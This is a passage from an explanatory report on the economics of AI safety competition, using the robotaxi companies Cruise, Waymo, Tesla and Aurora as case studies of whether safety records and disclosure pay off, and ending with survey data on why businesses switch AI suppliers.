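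*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) replaces the single prize with profits that continue until a disaster ends them for both firms. In the model, safety research advances at a steady pace, and the danger depends on how far the most capable AI model is ahead of that research. Both firms race when the danger is low, but when it is high enough, the leader has reason to pause until safety research or its rival catches up.

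The trailing firm keeps racing even then. Its weaker AI system adds no danger until it catches up with the leader's, so the firm can increase its profits without making a disaster more likely. In this model, continuing profits therefore restrain only the leader. The model leaves out the harm that a weak but carelessly built system could do, as well as the possibility of selling safety to customers.

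Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, however, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. The results differ because those teams make a single choice, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other over time.

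Whether a trailing developer sees itself in a race or a market depends partly on how much it thinks the prize is worth. Suppose it earns $300 million a year from cautious customers and expects to keep them for five years. If it neglected safety, it would lose them all, but its chance of winning a decisive prize would rise from 2% to 4%. Ignoring interest and the cost of a disaster, the gamble pays only if the prize is worth more than $75 billion. A developer that expects AGI to bring its inventor trillions of dollars would take that gamble, but one that expects rivals to copy any breakthrough within a year probably would not.

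RAND describes two ways an early lead in AGI could play out. Competitors could invest and imitate until the lead disappears, or AGI could differ from earlier technologies in a way that lets the leader stay ahead permanently. The AI market of 2026 looks more like the first case, with several firms near the top and trailing developers matching the leaders' released models within months. This is some reason to think a safer second firm can survive, though it doesn't rule out a decisive lead later.

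Even a lasting market would not solve the problem of harm to others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into three parts: discounting, the contest between firms, and harm to others. A market with room for several firms weakens only the contest between them.

The other important assumption is the size of the safety tax. If every precaution slows development, a trailing developer can't take many and still compete. Jensen and colleagues point out that the tax may be small or nonexistent where customers reject unsafe products. Their example is self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe.

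## What did safety do for Waymo and Cruise?

Robotaxi companies have already had to sell a machine as both capable and safe. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to run paid driverless taxis in San Francisco at all hours. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), lost its driverless permits less than three months later, and GM closed the robotaxi business in December 2024. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is still expanding.

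### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise had grown quickly. It began driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021, started charging for them in June 2022 and won permits for Phoenix that September. It also looked at Nashville, Austin, Japan and Dubai. Cruise advertised its safety too, publishing a comparison in September 2023 in which its cars had 65% fewer collisions over their first million driverless miles than human ride-hailing drivers in similar conditions.

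San Francisco's officials were less convinced. According to the City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), the city had asked the commission to make the companies meet safety requirements before they expanded. A week after the commission's vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, had Cruise halve its fleet.

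The fullest account of what happened next is a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the commission. Cruise and GM had hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 employees and contractors. The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the crash.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the light and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her at 18.6 miles an hour and stopped. It then drove on for about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles an hour, with her trapped underneath. Just before the impact, the sensors that the car used to locate a collision detected only her raised leg, so its software classified the crash as a side collision. The software was designed to pull over after a side collision instead of staying put. The car was already in the outermost lane, where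 it could have stopped, but an error in its map kept the software from detecting this.

Exponent judged that a human driver probably could not have avoided hitting her either. But an attentive driver would have known that the car had hit something and would have checked before driving on, so the dragging was the Cruise car's own failure.

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees had learned of the dragging, including some who briefed officials that day. The company planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and answer questions. Nobody from Cruise raised the dragging in any of the four meetings, and in three of them a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly in the video. In the fourth, the video ran properly and the officials asked about the dragging.

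| Who | What Cruise gave them on 3 October | When they received or saw the full video |
|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | A video call with connection trouble, and a written report without the dragging | Later that day |
| California DMV | A meeting with connection trouble | 13 October |
| California Public Utilities Commission | A phone call that left out the dragging | 19 October |
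| San Francisco's transport, police and fire agencies | A meeting in which the video ran properly | During the meeting |

Reporters saw only a clip that ended before the Cruise car reached the woman. Cruise had left its written reports to NHTSA largely to a paralegal. He didn't know about the dragging when he wrote the first report, and the follow-up ten days after the crash also left it out. Cruise described the dragging in a recall report to NHTSA on 2 November and added it to its crash reports the next day, after GM had pressed for a complete account.

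The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, after learning of the dragging from another agency. The DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives several grounds, including that the cars were "not safe for the public's operation" and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV wrote in the suspension order that the omission made it harder to judge whether Cruise's cars were safe.

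Whether Cruise meant to deceive anyone is still debatable. Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead. The firm's best argument is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours, which would be strange if it were hiding the dragging from the DMV. However, the firm did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, pointed out that the firm's clients included GM and that its report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but not GM's.

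Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced an agreement to defer prosecution for three years in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The admission makes Quinn Emanuel's kinder conclusion hard to rely on, even though companies sometimes accept charges to avoid a trial.

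### What did the crash cost, and what did the concealment cost?

Cruise's fines were small, totaling about $2.1 million, and all were for reporting violations. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million under NHTSA's *Consent Order* and $500,000 in the criminal case. It also paid the California Public Utilities Commission $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

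The crash itself led Cruise to settle with the injured woman, reportedly for between $8 million and $12 million. Cruise also recalled 950 vehicles, though the fix was a software update that would have kept the car still after the impact.

It is harder to say why Cruise lost its permits, because the DMV objected both to how the cars drove and to what Cruise had told it. On 16 October NHTSA, which already had the full video, opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, citing four incidents. So Cruise would probably have faced a pause even if it had reported the crash openly. But the suspension had no end date, and Cruise had to satisfy an agency that no longer trusted it. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension the direct result of a "self-inflicted wound". Much of Cruise's senior leadership left, and the company cut 24% of its workforce.

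GM (2024) gave different reasons for closing the business, citing the time and money needed to expand it and an increasingly competitive market. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year. Cruise had run up over $10 billion in operating losses since 2016 on less than $500 million of revenue, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. Most of those losses came before the crash. Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024) reported that GM had also just scaled back its plans for electric cars.

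These reasons are connected to the lost permits. Cruise spent much of 2024 restarting tests in Phoenix, Houston and Dallas while Waymo added passengers, so the suspension helped to create the competition that GM complained of. At $1 billion a year, the thirteen and a half months between the suspension and GM's decision cost more than $1.1 billion, over 500 times the fines. GM would have spent much of that money anyway, but without the suspension it would have paid for growth. A more patient owner might have kept going, but GM was already losing so much that a long absence from the road was probably enough to tip its decision.

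### How does Waymo compare itself with human drivers?

The DMV's order applied only to Cruise, and Waymo kept carrying passengers in San Francisco. Waymo has since published more evidence about its safety than any other robotaxi company.

Waymo calculates its crash rates from the crashes that it, like every driverless operator, must report to NHTSA. It sorts them by outcome, such as any injury or a serious injury, and divides each count by the miles its cars drove with no human driver. For the human rate, it divides police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas by the miles those vehicles drove, leaving out freeways.

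Waymo then raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because some streets are much more dangerous than others.

By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. The published figures imply that they were in about 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or death, and that human drivers would have been in about 58 over the same distance.

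Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the human rate falls to about 2.56, and Waymo still has 74% fewer injury crashes. Location matters more than this allowance. The human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a careless choice of streets could easily distort the result.

Waymo's own researchers wrote the main peer-reviewed studies, which *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) summarises. Kusano and colleagues' 2024 study covered 7.1 million miles, and their 2025 study covered 56.7 million. In the later paper, Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

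Swiss Re, which insures insurers, worked with Waymo on a study of liability claims. Claims are a useful check because people outside Waymo usually decide whether to file them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the results for 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than recent cars with modern driver assistance. The counts behind the main comparison were small, though. Waymo had two injury claims, where human drivers would have had about 26.

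The most independent study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of driverless crashes between 2021 and 2024 and judged that an ordinary person would have reported about 22% of them to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

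| Study | Who did it | Driverless miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | Waymo | 7.1 million | 55% fewer police-reported crashes, 80% fewer injury crashes |
| Insurance claims, 2024 | Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | 88% fewer property-damage claims, 92% fewer injury claims |
| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | Waymo | 56.7 million | 92% fewer crashes injuring pedestrians |
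| Teoh and colleagues, 2026 | IIHS | About 50 million | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Waymo's website, June 2026 | Waymo | 271.3 million | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious injury or death |

The IIHS figure may well be too low, because human drivers often don't report crashes they should. The IIHS injury result almost matches Waymo's own, which is good evidence that Waymo didn't simply choose a method that makes its cars look safer.

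The results for single cities agree less well. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) puts Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco only 35% below the human rate, and in Austin 4% above it on a small sample. On its website, Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Part of the difference must come from IIHS also counting crashes that damaged only property. Waymo's weighting of dangerous streets may explain some of the rest.

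### What do the critics say?

Waymo's overall injury figures probably overstate how much safer a passenger is, because driverless cars often crash with no passengers inside to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. In the crashes Jang compared, someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of the human ones. When the driverless car had passengers, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Empty cars can't explain why Waymo's cars injure so few pedestrians.

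The companies also write the crash descriptions that researchers depend on. Jang used an AI model to classify, from these descriptions, which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact indicated that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model's classification matched in only 7. Human readers may do better, but they would have to rely on the same descriptions.

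Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that being safer than humans is an unacceptable standard because humans drive so badly. A passenger's usual alternative is an Uber or Lyft driver, who may be safer than the average motorist. Analysts also object that Waymo's record comes only from city roads it has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). By RAND's calculation, 271 million miles is far too little driving to compare death rates.

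Crash data miss some dangerous behaviour. In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* notes that such incidents rarely appear in the figures Waymo must report.

School buses are the most serious example. American drivers must stop when one is letting children on or off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus, and Austin's school district had counted at least 19 similar violations by late November. Waymo recalled its software in December, but a car passed another stopped bus in Austin in January 2026, and the National Transportation Safety Board began its own inquiry. That month a Waymo car also hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA opened a further investigation.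 Waymo replied that the car had braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact, and that an attentive human would have hit the child at a higher speed.

Waymo's statistics include the Santa Monica crash, but they leave out a car that illegally passes a school bus without touching anyone, however close it comes to a child. Any safety record that counts only harm will miss dangerous driving that hurts no one, so it takes outsiders, such as a school district with cameras on its buses, to catch it.

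Even so, studies using different methods, including one by researchers with no stake in Waymo, agree that its cars crash much less than human drivers do on the roads where Waymo operates. These studies cannot show whether Waymo is safer than its driverless rivals. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company publishes its mileage.

### What has Waymo earned from it?

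Waymo's business has grown very fast. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that Waymo gave 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025. In February 2026 Waymo announced that it was giving more than 400,000 a week, and it raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion. In the first half of 2026 its cars drove about 92 million driverless miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin and the San Francisco area, more than half as many as in all previous years combined.

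By November 2024, Waymo had 22% of ride-hailing in the part of San Francisco it served, according to the data company YipitData. That matched Lyft's share but was well below Uber's. Cruise, Waymo's only driverless competitor there, had taken its cars off the road about a year earlier.

Waymo's growth does not mean it is profitable. Alphabet does not report Waymo's results separately, and the division that includes it lost $4.4 billion in 2024.

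Waymo also charges more than its competitors with human drivers. Obi, an app that compares ride prices, collected average fares in San Francisco in the spring of 2025 and again at the end of the year.

| Average fare | Waymo | Uber | Lyft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | $20.43 | $15.58 | $14.44 |
| End of 2025 | $19.69 | $17.47 | $15.47 |

The premium over Uber fell from 31% to 13% in those months, even as evidence of Waymo's safety grew. If passengers had mainly been paying for safety, the premium would probably have fallen less. Much of the premium more likely came from scarcity, since Waymo had few cars and many people wanted to try them.

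Tips also complicate the comparison, because a robotaxi has no driver to tip. With a 15% tip, the average Uber ride costs $20.09, more than the average Waymo ride.

By a rough calculation, Waymo's extra safety should be worth only about 41 cents to a passenger on a three-mile ride, less than a fifth of the $2.22 premium over Uber at the end of 2025. Based on Waymo's own crash rates, it avoids about 0.6 crashes with a serious injury and 8.7 with a lesser one over a million such rides. If avoiding a serious injury is worth $2 million and avoiding a lesser one $50,000, the extra safety is worth about $1.64 per ride to everyone on the road. The passenger's share is about 41 cents if the passenger is the person hurt in a quarter of those crashes.

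The other $1.23 goes to pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars. Waymo cannot recover it through fares because these people don't pay Waymo, which makes this a small-scale example of external harm.

Passengers may value safety more than this. Some feel safer without a stranger at the wheel, which has nothing to do with crash rates. Others like the quiet, the privacy, or the novelty. Nobody has cleanly separated these motives, and it can't be done from fares alone.

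Safety has probably earned Waymo far more by letting it keep operating than by attracting passengers. A robotaxi company in California can't sell rides without permits, so its whole business there depends on a good safety record. Cruise's behaviour also put Waymo's permits at some risk. On the day of Cruise's suspension, the San Francisco City Attorney repeated the city's call to reverse the expansion of driverless cars in general. A company that can show its own safety record is better able to persuade officials not to hold a rival's failure against it.

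### How far does the comparison carry over?

Waymo's success can't show that safety makes up for weaker technology, because Waymo was never a trailing developer. It began in 2009 as a Google project and opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, a year before Cruise carried its first driverless passengers in San Francisco. Its technology and its safety evidence also improved together, since a car that detects pedestrians sooner drives both better and more safely.

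The more useful comparison may be with Uber and Lyft. Their drivers will go almost anywhere, while Waymo's cars serve a limited area and for years didn't take paying passengers on freeways. Waymo still won a large share of San Francisco's ride-hailing market while charging higher prices. So customers will sometimes pay more for a product that does less, provided it does what they need. This is mildly encouraging for an AI developer with a narrow, well-tested product, although Waymo's customers were also paying for a more pleasant ride.

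Cruise's collapse is a clearer warning, because its published comparison with human drivers did not protect it once regulators believed it had withheld information from them. A trailing developer that competes on evidence of safety is especially vulnerable to such a loss of trust, since one misleading incident report gives customers reason to doubt the rest of its evidence. It is also less likely than a capability leader to have an owner who will fund the years it takes to win those customers back.

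## How have the companies behind Waymo competed?

Tesla and Aurora both followed Waymo in putting vehicles on public roads without human drivers, but they competed in nearly opposite ways. Tesla offers cheap rides and kept the details of its robotaxi crashes secret for most of the first year. Aurora, which develops a driving system for long-distance trucks, published the outline of a safety case in 2021 and postponed its driverless service until it had finished the case for its first route.

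### Tesla's cheap and fast expansion

Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Tesla uses only cameras, which makes its cars cheaper, and trains its software partly on recordings from customers' cars. Tesla also builds its own vehicles, while Waymo has to buy cars from other manufacturers and refit them.

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). An employee rode in each car as a safety monitor. Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026, but weeks later Electrek's *Tesla reports another ‘Robotaxi’ crash, still only has a single unsupervised car* found only one car without them. The service grew quickly after that.

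| Date | Tesla's robotaxi service |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | About a dozen cars in Austin, all with monitors |
| January 2026 | First rides without a monitor |
| Late July 2026 | 380,000 driverless miles in total |
| Early September 2026 | 1 million driverless miles |
| Mid-October 2026 | 3.1 million driverless miles, 558,000 of them in one week |
| Early December 2026 | More than 1,300 cars, including some with human supervisors |

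The July and September totals are Tesla's own figures, reported in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). By late November the company served eight cities in Texas and Florida, as well as the San Francisco Bay Area, where its cars still have drivers.

In the week ending 18 October, Tesla drove 438,000 driverless miles in Austin, more than the 406,000 a week that Waymo had averaged there in the spring. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that it "was never a real contest". Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Waymo had averaged 3.9 million miles a week nationally in the spring, seven times Tesla's best week.

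On 2 December, Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari noted in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company had not explained whether this included miles with a human supervisor. It probably did, because Tesla would otherwise have had to average about a million driverless miles a week from mid-October, nearly twice its best week until then.

### Do riders prefer the cheaper car?

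The price-comparison app Obi (2026) first included Tesla in its San Francisco figures at the end of 2025, when the median ride cost $7.39 with Tesla and $17.25 with Waymo. Obi repeated the comparison in March and April 2026 and published the percentage change in each company's average fare. The second column below shows the first column's prices adjusted by those percentages.

| Average fare | End of 2025 | March to mid-April 2026 |
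|---|---|---|
| Tesla | $8.17 | about $11.50 |
| Lyft | $15.47 | about $17.30 |
| Uber | $17.47 | about $18.30 |
| Waymo | $19.69 | about $23.20 |

Tesla's lower fares evidently did not force Waymo to charge less. Waymo raised its fares by 18%, and its premium over Uber went from 13% back up to about 27%. Tesla's fares rose by 41% but were still half of Waymo's.

That is weaker evidence of a preference for safety than it looks. The Tesla rides in this comparison all had a human driver, so passengers were not choosing between two driverless cars with different safety records. They also had to wait longer for a Tesla, and Obi's chief executive told Sherwood News that Tesla could not stay competitive with such waits. A Reuters reporter in Dallas needed nearly two hours for a trip that normally takes 20 minutes, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.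 Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) said Tesla was probably subsidising its rides.

Safety should matter little to a passenger who compares these fares. By the rough calculation for Waymo, its safety advantage over human drivers is worth about 41 cents to the passenger on a three-mile ride. Even if Tesla's cars were no safer than the average driver, a selfish passenger would choose one for a discount of well under a dollar, and the actual discount is almost $12.

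### How much does Tesla disclose?

Tesla, like every driverless operator, has to describe its crashes to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. For most of a year, it was the only operator to black out every description as confidential, arguing that competitors could use the details to judge its progress. Tesla released the descriptions in May 2026, and Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* printed an account of each crash.

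Most of the 17 crashes were undramatic. In seven, another road user ran into a Tesla that was stopped or creeping forward. In eight, the Tesla hit something stationary, such as a chain, a trailer hitch or a kerb. All 17 cars had human monitors on board, one of whom sought medical attention after an SUV hit the car from behind. Electrek, which had criticised Tesla's secrecy, concluded that the company would have looked better if it had published the crash descriptions from the start.

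The reports also showed that some of the cars had remote human drivers. When a Tesla gets stuck, an employee elsewhere can take over and steer it. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted five crashes under remote drivers by September 2026. In two of them, Tesla did not mention the remote driver in the field meant for that information. Motorhead found no crashes under remote drivers in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. This matters when comparing the companies, because a driverless mile in a Tesla may include help from a person at the hardest moments.

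Tesla's public claims have been harder to check than its federal reports. In July 2026 its head of AI software told investors that the robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles without a monitor and had "zero notable incidents" (Compton, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*, 2026). Motorhead counted about three crashes a month involving the driverless cars from May to July. They may all have been trivial, but Tesla decides what "notable" means, as DSHR's Blog (2026) objected.

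Tesla's best-known statistics come from a different product, its Full Self-Driving software, whose users sit at the wheel and are supposed to correct its mistakes. *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* (O'Kane, 2025) describes the company's claim that customers using the software travel about 5 million miles between major collisions. That figure reflects the driver and the software together, while Waymo's crash rates cover only miles with nobody at the wheel.

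Tesla came closer to Waymo's practice in October 2026, when it began publishing weekly driverless mileage. An automated summary by DoNews (2026) gives a total of 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) with no injuries. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes over that distance. Yet Motorhead found a driverless crash in August or September that put someone in hospital. Tesla may define injuries or driverless miles differently. One injury crash instead of nine would still be a very good result, but Cruise's experience suggests that a company should explain such a discrepancy before a regulator asks.

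### Is Tesla safer than a human driver?

Fortune (2026) found that Tesla's robotaxis, which then had safety monitors, crashed four to eight times as often as human drivers, based on the robotaxis' first 14 crashes over an estimated 800,000 miles. The lower figure uses Tesla's estimate that an American driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, and the higher one uses a federal estimate of one crash every 500,000 miles.

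This comparison is probably too harsh, because robotaxi companies have to report small scrapes that ordinary drivers often don't.

A fairer estimate starts with Motorhead's count of 24 Tesla crashes in nearly 2 million driverless miles up to September 2026, or about 12 per million miles. If the 22% share that IIHS counted as police-reportable also holds for Tesla, about five of those crashes would be police-reportable, or 2.6 per million miles. That rate is between the IIHS figures of 1.28 for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

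Tesla's crash rate is estimated from only five crashes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.8 and 5.8. Tesla could be as safe as Waymo or more dangerous than the average driver, even before accounting for the different cities they operate in. After more than a year of service, Tesla has no evidence that would let a careful passenger rank its safety against Waymo's.

### What have the doubts cost Tesla?

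The most expensive case concerned Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system. In 2019 a driver using it in Key Largo, Florida, bent down to look for his phone. The car ran through a junction and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing by a parked vehicle. In August 2025 a federal jury put a third of the blame on Tesla and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The victims' lawyers accused Tesla of withholding crash data that their expert later recovered from the car. Tesla denied hiding it deliberately.

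NHTSA also opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility, and another a year later into cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road.

A California judge found that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" had misled buyers about what Tesla's cars could do. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles accepted that finding in December 2025 and threatened Tesla with a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell cars. Tesla stopped using the Autopilot name in its marketing to avoid the suspension, as *Tesla’s FSD Logs 8.2B Miles with 7x Fewer Collisions* notes.

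Investors hardly reacted to the Florida verdict, which came to about 0.02% of Tesla's roughly $1 trillion value. Three months later, shareholders approved a pay package for Musk worth up to $1 trillion, with a million robotaxis among its targets. Riders don't seem to have stayed away either, since driverless mileage grew as fast as Tesla could add cars. But nobody can tell how many more people would have ridden if Tesla had better evidence of safety.

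Tesla's approach has held it back in getting permits. Texas and Florida require little of driverless operators, and Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* attributes the concentration of Tesla's fleet in those states to their lighter rules. California requires companies to test with drivers and report the results before they can remove the drivers. As of early 2026, Tesla had reported no autonomous test miles to California for years and had not applied for a driverless permit. In November, it still could not offer paid driverless rides there.

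That is costly in a business built on low fares. If a Bay Area driver costs $25 an hour and completes two rides in that hour, the driver alone costs $12.50 a ride, more than the average Tesla fare in the spring.

Zoox, a much smaller operator, has gone further in California. Its cars have no steering wheel or pedals, so they needed an exemption from federal standards written for human drivers. In August 2025, NHTSA exempted them for demonstrations, so Zoox could carry the public in Las Vegas and San Francisco but couldn't charge for rides. By November 2026, according to Motorhead, Zoox could run paid driverless rides in California. Carscoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* (2026) reported that August that the rides might cost more than an Uber. Zoox still has to show that it can earn money from them.

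### Did a safety case pay off for Aurora?

Aurora is the closest example of a vehicle company that staked its business on assurance. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, founded it with two other engineers in 2017. Its published safety case starts from the claim that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads, and divides this into five parts:

- The system drives well when everything works.
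- It stays safe when something breaks.
- The company finds and fixes problems as they appear.
- The vehicle can withstand foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events.
- The company itself is trustworthy.

Aurora breaks each part into narrower claims until engineers can attach evidence to them, such as test results or a record of how the company handles employees' safety concerns. Before the launch, it regularly published a measure of how much of the safety case for its first route, between Dallas and Houston, was complete. Outsiders could see the structure of the argument and the reported progress, but they mostly couldn't check the evidence, as a sceptical buyer would want to, so this only partly met the standard of demonstrable safety.

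Aurora had good reason not to rely on statistics. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, puts Aurora's total at 440,000 miles by June 2026. Even with no crashes, that distance would show with 95% confidence only that Aurora had fewer than about seven crashes per million miles. Human truck drivers have about 1.5 police-reported crashes per million miles, so a company with this little mileage needs another kind of argument.

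Aurora's safety case took time to finish. The company had once aimed to start driverless deliveries in late 2023, and in October 2024 it moved its latest target from the end of that year to April 2025. Its operations used about $600 million of cash in 2024, so at that rate the extra four months cost roughly $200 million. It made its first commercial driverless deliveries in the spring of 2025. Within weeks, the truck's manufacturer, Paccar, asked it to put an observer back in the driver's seat because the vehicle contained prototype parts. Aurora had not persuaded its partner with the safety case, and it agreed to the request while maintaining that the truck did not need an observer.

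By mid-2026 Aurora had customers but very little revenue. 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial site, gives second-quarter revenue of $2 million and a loss of $270 million. Aurora expected revenue of $14 million to $16 million for the whole year. It was using $225 million a quarter, so its almost $1.2 billion in cash and short-term investments would last about 16 months.

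Aurora's largest deal is a memorandum with the freight company Hirschbach, which plans to add 500 Aurora-equipped trucks in 2027 and 2028. Aurora wants at least 85 cents a mile from customers who own their trucks. If each truck drove 200,000 miles a year, the deal would bring in about $85 million annually, less than a tenth of the money Aurora's operations now use.

Those 200,000 miles also suggest why Hirschbach is interested. Aurora expects 200 driverless trucks to earn about $80 million a year at $2 or more per mile, which implies nearly that distance for each truck. A human driver has to stop after 11 hours at the wheel and typically covers about half as much. A truck that rarely stops is valuable as long as its safety record is good enough to let it run. These customers seem to need that level of safety before they will buy, but to be paying for the extra miles.

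Aurora's rivals show that driverless trucking is a hard business with or without a safety case. TuSimple ran a truck on Arizona highways with nobody aboard in December 2021, more than three years before Aurora's launch. In April 2022, one of its trucks swerved into a concrete barrier with a safety driver on board, and federal officials investigated. Disputes over TuSimple's ties to China also damaged the company, and by the end of 2023 it was closing its American business.

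Kodiak chose an easier task and began driverless deliveries on private oilfield roads in Texas around the start of 2025. By October 2026 its founder was talking about prioritizing highways, and Volvo and its partners had launched a service in Texas, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026). Aurora's long preparation may have helped it avoid TuSimple's fate but hasn't kept competitors out.

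Aurora is also an imperfect example of a trailing firm. Waymo closed its trucking programme in 2023, which left Aurora among the leaders in highway trucks. Aurora avoided competing with a stronger rival by choosing a different market, and nobody has shown that its safety case would have won passengers from Waymo.

### What carries over to AI models?

Tesla's growth suggests that developers may struggle to sell safety to the general public. Cheap products can spread quickly with little evidence that they are safe when buyers bear little of the harm and the authorities don't demand proof. Many uses of AI meet these conditions, from drafting advertisements to answering homework questions.

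Permit requirements favour safe companies more than any other part of the vehicle market does, but most AI models need no permit. Cruise had to stop its driverless rides when California suspended its permits, whereas a hospital can start using a new AI model the day it comes out. A trailing AI developer therefore has to win over each customer separately, while Waymo or Zoox can open a whole market by satisfying a few agencies.

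Vehicle crashes are also easier to count than an AI model's errors. A crash is obvious, federal rules require a report, and outsiders can use the number of miles driven to calculate a crash rate. A hospital may miss an AI model's errors, and usually only the developer knows how many tasks the model has processed for all its customers. Tesla's redactions delayed outside scrutiny by less than a year because the crash reports existed, whereas there may be no report of an AI model's errors to release.

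Every robotaxi company can use the human driver as its benchmark, and voters and officials understand what it means to crash less often than people do. General-purpose AI models have no such common standard because the same model is used to write computer programs, advise patients and translate contracts. But a customer can create one for a narrow job. A pharmacy could compare how many errors its staff miss with how many the model misses, which may be more useful to it than any ranking of developers.

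Aurora makes its safety case one route at a time, an approach that would suit a job like checking prescriptions. A developer could write a safety case for checking repeat prescriptions and extend it to new ones later. But Aurora's route from Dallas to Houston changes slowly, while an AI developer would have to update its case for every new model.

The leaders' slow expansion also gives trailing robotaxi companies some protection. Waymo needs cars, depots and permits before it can serve another city, so until then Tesla may be the only robotaxi service there. An AI leader with enough computing power can offer a new model to customers around the world on the same day, so a trailing AI developer will rarely find a market that the leaders haven't reached.

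## Do customers choose AI suppliers for their safety?

Companies that buy AI usually rank security near the top when asked what they want from a supplier, but they spend most of their money on the developers with the most capable models. They may treat safety as a minimum that the leaders already meet. If so, a trailing developer gains little by exceeding it.

### What buyers say

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, has twice asked companies why they change language models. Security and safety came first by a narrow margin in 2024, and performance came first by a wide margin in mid-2025.

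| Reason for changing models | 2024 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety (2024) or security and compliance (2025) | 46% | 22% |
| Price | 44% | 36% |
| Performance | 42% | 61% |
| Expanded capabilities | 41% | – |

The 2024 figures come from Menlo's report, as quoted by Willison (2024), and the later ones come from *Changing of the guard*, an article on the German technology news site heise.

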